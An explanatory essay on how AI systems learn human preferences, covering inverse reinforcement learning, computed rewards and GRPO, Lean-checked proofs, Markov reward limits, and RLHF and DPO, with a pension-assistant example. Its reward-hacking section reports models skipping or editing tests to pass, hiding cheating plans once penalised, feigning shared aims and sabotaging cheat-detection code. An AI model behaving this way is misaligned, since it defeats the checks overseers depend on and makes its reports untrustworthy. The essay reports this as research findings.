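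Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into what a person wants and how the person turns those wants into actions. They call the second part a planner, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. To make the inference as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing.

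Now consider a saver who moves their pension into cash whenever the stock market falls. At least three descriptions fit.

| Person | Reward for moving to cash | Reward for staying invested | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the higher reward | Move to cash |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lower reward | Move to cash |
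| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always move to cash after a fall | Move to cash |

An assistant would help the saver move faster if it believed the first description, try to stop them if it believed the second, and have no reason to do either if it believed the third. Any reward can be made to fit any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward. More observation can't show which description is right, because all three predict everything the saver will ever do equally well.

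Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the saver's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each description in the table adds only a few instructions to that program, such as "give a one to whatever the saver does, then pick the highest". All three are therefore about as simple as any description that fits can be.

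Most people would give a fourth description, in which the saver wants a comfortable retirement but panics when prices fall. Simplicity doesn't favour this description either. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, the program describes a saver who wants to be poor and is bad at pursuing that goal. The new program produces the same behaviour and is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description is longer than those in the table, because human error is complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person would have to include many such details and specify what counts as an error, which people disagree about. Their conclusion doesn't really depend on this conjecture,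 because even if the sensible description were the shortest, those in the table would be nearly as short.

The result depends on the computer language the programs are written in. Someone could design a language in which the right description has a very short name, but they would have to know the right description already.

An observer therefore has to bring in assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which can't come from watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that statements about what is never establish what ought to be. They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of them, since people write constantly about one another's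 motives and mistakes.

Some of the assumptions are also easy to accept. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out the anti-rational saver. But we still can't tell a saver who panics from one who is cautious, and a pension assistant would have to do that before it could give advice.

### Why an accurate model isn't enough

Paul Christiano, lead author on the backflip paper, had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any series of observations. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

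Although a more accurate model is usually better in machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of an adviser, like a perfect clone, repeats the adviser's bad advice after a crash. To do better, a system needs a model of the adviser's errors to identify which behaviour to discard as mistaken. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Accuracy can't select the right error model, because explanations based on panic and on a preference for safety can predict the same letters.

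Models of human error were very simple at the time, and most just added random noise to good decisions. Christiano objected that people aren't rational agents with noise on top. He suggested that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, but people don't want a pension assistant to pursue that goal.

The argument matters less when matching a good expert is enough, because Abbeel and Ng's method can do that without modeling the expert's mistakes. Christiano also accepted that a simple error model works in narrow domains where people behave fairly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

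Asking the person doesn't fully avoid the problem. Christiano's table would include their answers to any question, but those answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Taking them at face value means assuming that people know what they want and say so. This normative assumption is often reasonable.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

Researchers have responded by making specific assumptions about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that infers a person's preferences and certain biases together. One bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value drops steeply over a short delay and more gradually after that.

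For example, a saver might divide the value of any sum by one plus the number of years until it arrives. Offered £100 now or £150 in a year, the saver compares 100 with 75 and takes the £100. If both dates are five years further off, the saver compares about 17 with about 21 and prefers to wait for the £150. But when the five years have passed, the saver takes the £100, despite having sincerely planned to wait.

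Suppose someone plans to save for retirement but spends the money year after year. Under a model that allows only for random noise, the spending implies that retirement hardly matters to them. Under a model that includes hyperbolic discounting, the same spending can fit a person who cares about retirement but keeps giving in to temptation, particularly if they have also signed up in advance to pay more into their pension later. The researcher has to know which biases to include. Somebody also has to decide that the plan to save is what the person really wants and the spending is the mistake, when others might say that the person enjoys life and makes unrealistic plans.

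In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues instead assume that people have limited foresight. In their model, people plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. Someone may therefore walk into a dead end because they didn't look far enough ahead, not because they wanted to be there, so the system can infer goals even from plans that fail.

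A more flexible approach is to learn people's errors from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method a promising first try. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise, then adjusts that planner to fit a person who makes systematic errors. This works if people's real planning is close enough to the starting point. The alternative is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. A firm could watch savers play an investment game with a stated goal, see how they fall short, and use that pattern to interpret their real pension choices. This assumes that people make the same mistakes with their own money as in a game.

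Two papers from May 2026 relax the assumption of competence in other ways. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what suits them, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best one.

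Under that assumption, the observer can't in general learn more than which option the viewer likes best. Someone who watches thrillers every night might dislike everything else or like it all equally. To recover the whole reward, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need a stronger assumption. The viewer must choose noisily, picking better-liked films more often according to the maximum-entropy formula, and the viewer's estimates of how good the films are must become accurate over time. How often the viewer picks each kind of film then shows how much they like it. Both results are mathematical and assume that the person being observed ends up knowing what is good, so neither applies to a saver who makes the same mistake for forty years.

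In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study groups of demonstrators who each fall short in different ways. Their method needs an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. It discards any reward under which a demonstrator would fall further short than their limit allows. A strict enough limit rules out the anti-rational saver, who by definition does as badly as possible. The zero reward meets every limit, so the method also selects, from the rewards that remain, the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse.

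They tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the policy that was best under the true reward fell short of the top score under the inferred reward, ideally zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives a high reward to whatever the demonstrators did most often, and most of them were wrong about most portals.

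The pattern was similar when a language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The new method ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

In both experiments, somebody in the group knew the right answer to each part of the problem. If every adviser in a firm panics in a crash, adding more advisers won't correct the mistake. The limits are also hard to set for real people, because judging how far an adviser falls short requires some idea of what good advice is. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but someone has to judge that performance too.

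### Which goals show in behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works best when people pursue stable goals competently and the observer can see what they are responding to. A taxi driver's dislike of hard left turns meets these conditions well. Drivers face the choice many times a day, know the roads and feel the result within minutes, and the observer can see the turns on a map. Even in this case, a driver who avoided a road because of traffic might appear to dislike that type of road, since Ziebart and colleagues' counts don't include traffic.

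An adviser's trade-off between growth and safety is harder to infer. The system has plenty of examples because the adviser makes similar recommendations for many savers. But it doesn't have access to all the adviser's reasons, and serious market crashes are too rare for it to learn much about how the adviser behaves during one.

Goals that people habitually fail to act on are the hardest to infer from behavior. If a saver means to put more aside and never does, their bank records look just like those of someone who doesn't care about retirement. A system that assumes people are roughly rational will wrongly conclude that the saver doesn't care either, and will become more certain of this with each year of records. The saver could tell the system what they want, but someone would first have to decide that the system should give the saver's word more weight than the records.

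## Which preferences can be turned into a reward that a program computes?

When somebody can write the reward down, nobody has to infer it from behaviour. In the pension letter, that is true of the arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts about a third as much. E is an average over everything that might happen while the policy acts.

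A language model answering a question usually gets a single reward at the end. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward, J(π), is then the proportion of questions the model gets right.

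Unlike in cloning, the attempts come from the policy itself, so it has to succeed occasionally before training can make success more likely.

### One update in numbers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. Lambert traces it to DeepSeekMath, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The firm later used the approach on a larger scale to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *OR Else* (2026).

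Suppose the assistant answers the same question eight times: what will this saver's pension be worth at 67, in today's money? Two answers are right and get a 1. The other six forget to adjust for inflation and get a 0. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of the group, using a formula set out in *DAPO* (2025):

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

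Training makes every token in the right answers a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely, in proportion to these advantages. To see how much difference one update makes, imagine a model with a single adjustable weight that controls only whether it adjusts for inflation, which it currently does 25% of the time. Raising the weight slightly raises the log-probability of adjusting by 0.75 times the change, and lowers the log-probability of not adjusting by 0.25 times the change. Averaged over the eight answers, the push on the weight is

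(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 ≈ 0.43

With a step size of 0.5, the weight goes up by about 0.22, and the model now adjusts for inflation about 29% of the time. A real model has billions of weights, but the same kind of calculation applies to each.

The algorithm can take several steps using the same eight answers. To keep those steps from changing the model too much, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the answers. If the limit is 20% and a token started at 0.20, the algorithm gives no extra credit for raising it above 0.24 in a right answer or lowering it below 0.16 in a wrong one. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

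This calculation doesn't identify which step made an answer right, so if a right answer contains a pointless paragraph about bond yields, the update makes that paragraph more likely too. Over many questions the effect should mostly cancel out, because such paragraphs will turn up in wrong answers as well.

Some side effects don't cancel out. The standard version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the correction it would get in a wrong answer of 100. This can favour long answers. *OR Else* mentions Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm that addresses this bias.

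### What makes a preference fit

If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens particularly with problems that are too easy or too hard. A model that is right 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups. A model can therefore learn a preference this way only if it already satisfies that preference now and then.

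The test also has to be quick, because training uses it so often. Scoring eight answers to each of 1,000 questions takes 8,000 tests. That is a little over two hours of work for a program that takes one second per test, but more than 1,300 hours for a person who takes ten minutes. Waiting to see whether the saver is comfortable in twenty years' time would take far too long.

Long answers are hard to reward by exact match, even when a good reference answer is available. Suppose the reference is a 300-word letter and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The chance of reproducing the letter exactly is less than one in 10⁹⁰, so the reward would almost always be zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried rewarding the model's reasoning by the log-probability that the model assigned to the reference answer. In this example, that reward rises from about −208 to about −153 if the probability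 of each word increases to 0.6, so the model can learn from partial improvement.

This worked about as well as 0/1 rewards, or better, on mathematics problems with short answers. On long answers it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the models almost stopped writing out their reasoning, in effect going back to copying. A program can measure how closely a letter resembles a good one, but that doesn't test whether the letter is good.

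### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematical proofs suit computed rewards unusually well. A proof may take decades to find, but a program can check every step if someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results by an unreleased model. The set contained 722 manuscripts, and about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

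OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. Failing on most of the problems hardly mattered, since mathematicians can use the proofs that hold up and ignore the failed attempts. A pension firm, by contrast, couldn't try 4,000 retirement plans on the same saver and keep the best.

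A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had presented a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and included a version of the proof in Lean. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes in a 2026 piece of the same title, the system reached its solution about 88 hours after starting work, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

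These results show how far systems have come on problems whose answers can be checked. They are weaker evidence about how the systems were trained, because OpenAI has published very little about that. Its October release included summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and figures on the number of problems attempted, but the announcement didn't explain the training. OpenAI may have used rewards from Lean, rewards for correct final answers, or judgements of written proofs by people or other models. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call reinforcement learning the predominant approach to training models to reason, so it would be surprising if OpenAI had used no computed rewards.

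Even the source of the training data is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's coding tool to work on a related problem, asked whether the company had trained the model on those sessions, and reports getting no answer. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from such use had helped to improve its models. Popular AI found no evidence that the private work had trained this model.

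### A test and the wish behind it

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed, which may differ from the one they meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false and Lean would accept no proof of it. A different slip could make a hard theorem easy, and a program that rewarded accepted proofs would still reward a proof of the easy version.

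Checking the statement can be a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, has a machine-checked proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most intricate definitions. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

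The Navier–Stokes proof has a different problem, which Howlett describes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* The proof is correct and meets the prize's official terms, but those terms, written in 2000, were looser than most experts wanted. Mathematicians mostly want to know whether the equations allow a fluid's own motion to make its speed infinite. The prize problem also allows an outside force, and OpenAI's system used a very contrived one. Three mathematicians then proved that the method fails without that force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the prize problem settled and the main problem still open.

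Reward hacking is when a system gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a well-known early case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The trained policy circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the policy still scored higher than human players.

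The boat's designers could see the problem by watching the screen. It is harder to spot in software, where the reward often comes from running tests on a model's code. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to end a program early, or skip the tests, so that the testing system recorded a pass. The model often stated this plan in its reasoning. When they penalised it for such reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning the plan.

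*ImpossibleBench*, also from 2025, measured cheating by changing the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so any pass was a sign of cheating. Leading models often passed, some by editing the tests and others by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code meant to detect cheating. After ordinary RLHF with chat-style questions, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when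 working as an agent.

One remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on the tests, but most of the other bad behaviour didn't follow. This is probably because a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules more generally, and cheating with permission doesn't break a rule. The researchers had chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on and told the model how to do it, so the study doesn't show how often such behaviour arises in normal training. It does show that a model trained with a faulty test can learn bad behaviour that goes beyond wrong answers to the task.

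### Would a maintainer accept it?

Code can pass its tests without cheating and still be bad. A software project's maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark that assesses whether they would. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

One task asks for a new function that prints warnings and requires every warning in the program to use it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The printed text is identical, so a test that compares what the program prints will pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The solution therefore fails the maintainer's criteria.

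Lu and colleagues turned many such judgements into programs. One program runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the fault. Another checks whether the change touches files it should have left alone. A language model applies written criteria to judge qualities such as readability. The task writers also tried to get good marks with lazy or deliberately wrong solutions, then fixed the grading where these succeeded.

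The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), puts more weight on unstated requirements. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, a solution should fix both. The best model at the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A solution that meets every essential requirement can still lose marks for lesser faults, so these scores aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

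Progress has been quick, so models may be able to learn what maintainers want. The more lasting difficulty is the expert time that the test requires. Developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, a training set of 5,000 tasks, the number of prompts Yin and colleagues used, would take more than 200,000 hours of expert work. Versions that need less work are surely possible, but they would probably leave more gaps for a model to exploit.

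A maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee good code either. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's original change. Cognition's reviews often found subtle flaws in those original changes, and in one case an automated check found a security hole.

### Preferences that no reward on single steps can express

Reinforcement learning normally bases the reward for each step only on the current situation, the action and sometimes the situation that follows. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some preferences about behaviour can't be expressed by any reward of this form.

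One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the policy must take each action in exactly one situation. For instance, a robot might pass a plant every morning and evening and either water it or not. The owner wants the robot to water it once a day and doesn't care when. Watering earns a reward of m in the morning and e in the evening, and not watering earns 0.

| What the robot does | Reward per day | Acceptable to the owner? |
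|---|---|---|
| Waters in the morning only | m | Yes |
| Waters in the evening only | e | Yes |
| Waters both times | m + e | No |
| Never waters | 0 | No |

Both acceptable policies must earn more than never watering, so m and e must both be positive. But then watering twice earns more than watering once. Discounting reduces the evening reward's weight but doesn't change the argument.

Abel and colleagues also mention a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small simulated worlds. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. Such sets tended to be more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. A preference may also have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them, so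 a reward found in one world may not carry over to another.

A program can reward a robot for watering a plant exactly once a day if the reward can depend on history. If the robot's record of the situation includes whether it has already watered the plant today, the program can give 1 for the first watering and subtract 1 for a second. Or it can read the log each night and give 1 if it finds exactly one watering. The proof by Abel and colleagues doesn't rule out either method, because they assume that the reward can't depend on history.

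They doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. With two choices at each step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps. The plant example needs only one extra fact, but the designer has to know which one. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable single-step reward or shows that none exists. It requires a complete description of a small world and of the acceptable policies, and nobody has these for pension advice.

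The later paper *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for when a single-step reward can express three other kinds of task: those with several objectives, those where risk matters as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

Language models avoid part of the problem because the situation at each step includes everything written so far. A program that scores a finished letter can take account of anything in it. The problem returns when a preference concerns several letters. A pension firm may not mind whether letters open with the figure or with the explanation, as long as they all do the same. Scoring each letter separately can't capture that preference, for much the same reason as with the plant. The program would have to score a batch of letters together, so comparing eight attempts would mean writing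 and checking eight batches.

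## What does asking people to compare outputs add?

It is hard to write a program that tests whether a pension letter is easy to follow, but most savers could read two letters and say which is clearer. RLHF turns answers like these into a reward for training the policy. Language model developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations first, so raters compare letters that are already reasonable attempts.

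### Collecting the comparisons

The assistant writes two letters to the same saver, and a rater picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons like this to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people gave them more consistently. Two raters who prefer the same letter may still score it differently, with one giving it seven out of ten and the other five.

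The letter the rater picks only has to be better than the other one. Lambert points out that a model can learn from the choice even when both answers are wrong. If both letters get the saver's pension wrong, the rater can still pick the one that explains it more clearly.

Lambert also describes how firms collect comparisons now. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. A fairly small contract with a data supplier might cost $500,000 and deliver comparisons in weekly batches for six weeks. Many teams use judgements by other AI models instead of human ones, and nobody outside the leading developers knows how much of each kind those developers use.

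### From choices to scores

The reward model reads a letter and gives it a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers letter A to letter B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the formula Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers, reduced to a choice between two routes. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference between scores matters here too, so adding five to every letter's score wouldn't change the predictions.

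Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) about 1.49, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 3.32 / 4.81, or 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the rater picks A, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater picks B.

Training changes the scores in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. If the two scores could move freely and the step size were 1, a choice of A would raise A's score by 0.31 to 1.51 and lower B's by 0.31 to 0.09. The predicted chance of A would then rise to 81%. A choice of B would instead lower A's score by 0.69 and raise B's by 0.69. If many raters judged the pair and 69% of them chose A, these changes would cancel out on average. The reward model can therefore learn how strong a preference is from how often people express it, even though each choice records only a winner.

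In a real network, changing the weights to raise A's score also raises the scores of letters that resemble A, which is how the reward model can usefully score letters that no rater has seen.

The formula assumes that each letter has a single score. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices. The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. With that change, the predicted probability that a rater picks the higher-scored option can't go above 95%, however far apart the scores are.

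### Training with a penalty for drifting

The reward model has seen only a limited range of letters, and its scores may mean little for letters unlike those. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the saver's question, y is the letter, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The penalty grows as the policy makes a letter more likely than the starting model did, and β sets its weight. The log term's average over the policy's letters is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

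Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose a plain letter scores 1.2, and the policy has made it 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural log of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.23 and the letter's reward falls to 0.97. Another letter, full of odd reassurances, scores 1.5, but the policy has made it a billion times as likely. Its penalty is about 1.04, so its reward falls to 0.46. Raising the probability of each word in a 300-word letter by about 7% is enough to make the whole letter a billion times as likely.

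The penalty also keeps some variety in what the policy writes. With a reward model and a value of β, the ideal policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and β is 1, the ideal policy writes A 69% of the time when it writes one of the two. That is how often raters choose it. With β at 0.2, it writes A 98% of the time. With β at 0.05, it writes A about nine million times for every time it writes B. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but a small β can still turn a mild majority taste into something close to a rule. If training pushes the score too far, the summaries or letters get worse, which is the over-optimisation described earlier.

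### Leaving out the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on comparisons directly. Their method, usually called DPO, rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that the reward is on one side:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to calculate, but it depends only on the question. It is therefore the same for A and B, and it disappears when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a prediction of the rater's choice that uses only the policy and its starting model:

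P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy has become twice as likely to write A and half as likely to write B. The expression in the brackets is then 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is two in three. If the rater did prefer A, training makes A a little more likely relative to B. The change is largest for pairs where the predicted preference is wrong.

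DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't require generating text from the policy during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed RLHF at summarising and at answering single questions.

Later studies have been less favourable to training on a fixed set of choices. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), several groups got much stronger results by running DPO in rounds and collecting new pairs from the updated model each time. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies. The early comparisons didn't cover how the policy later played.

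### The founding experiments

The robot learned from about 900 comparisons to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether someone unfamiliar with the system could teach the backflip.

Contractors did most of the judging in their other experiments. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, the policy trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the task's real reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, people's comparisons worked better than those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher real reward. This was apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on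 human feedback never got past the first level. Short clips of that game can be confusing, so the raters may not have been able to tell which was better.

Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts, using short summaries written by the posters themselves as demonstrations. The researchers filtered about 3 million posts down to about 123,000 and gathered about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. They measured each model by how often raters preferred its summaries to the posters' own.

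A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained by RLHF won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times as large that had only copied demonstrations won 43%. One likely reason is that copying trains a model to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones.

Some of the advantage came from length, because the RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries. For models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and copying. Raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time after a correction for length. They also gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of that model's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those by a copying model of the same size.

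The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are more cost-effective than demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford an equal amount of carefully written summaries. RLHF beat a model trained to imitate summaries posted on Reddit, but that model might have done much better if it had been trained on summaries by paid writers.

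In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to a wide range of requests, from brainstorming to answering questions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts and the reward-model set about 33,000. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saves effort because ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and needed no further human judgements.

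Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 73.4% of the time over those from a model of the same size that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This second result is often quoted in support of RLHF, but it is a weaker test of what comparisons add, because InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and comparisons and GPT-3 on neither. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

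Even this comparison isn't equal, because InstructGPT was trained on rankings as well as demonstrations. It shows that rankings can add a lot to a model that has already learned from good examples. A pension firm that had already trained an assistant on its advisers' best letters could expect some further improvement from asking people to choose between letters the assistant wrote.

### Why judging can be easier to learn than doing

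People can often recognise a good letter that they couldn't have written, and RLHF makes use of that. A second possible advantage is that a rule for judging letters may be easier for the network to learn from the data than a rule for writing them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information about the raters than the comparisons it learns from. Training the policy directly on those comparisons should therefore work at least as well as using a reward model. They proved that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy.

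In practice, training with a reward model worked better. Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries, using DPO and the same fine-tuned starting model each time. For direct training, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. For two-stage training, they first fitted a reward model to those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and they ran DPO on the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when they used less of the data.

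The two methods took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain why two-stage training helped. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage barely helped, so having more summaries to train on didn't seem to be the reason either. Two-stage training also still helped when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, which makes it less likely that the reason is that reward models handle varied data better.

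They favour the explanation that the reward is simpler than the policy. In their example of a maze, a network that judges routes only needs to learn that those reaching the exit without going through a wall are better than all others, while a network that walks the maze has to learn which way to turn at every point. Two-stage training first finds a simple rule for judging, then searches only for policies that do well under it. Direct training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't the best policy for any simple reward.

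The rule "answer the saver's question in the first paragraph" is short and easy to check in a pension letter, but writing a letter that follows it requires choosing hundreds of words and putting them in the right order.

If this is right, a reward model shouldn't need to be as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one picked no better.

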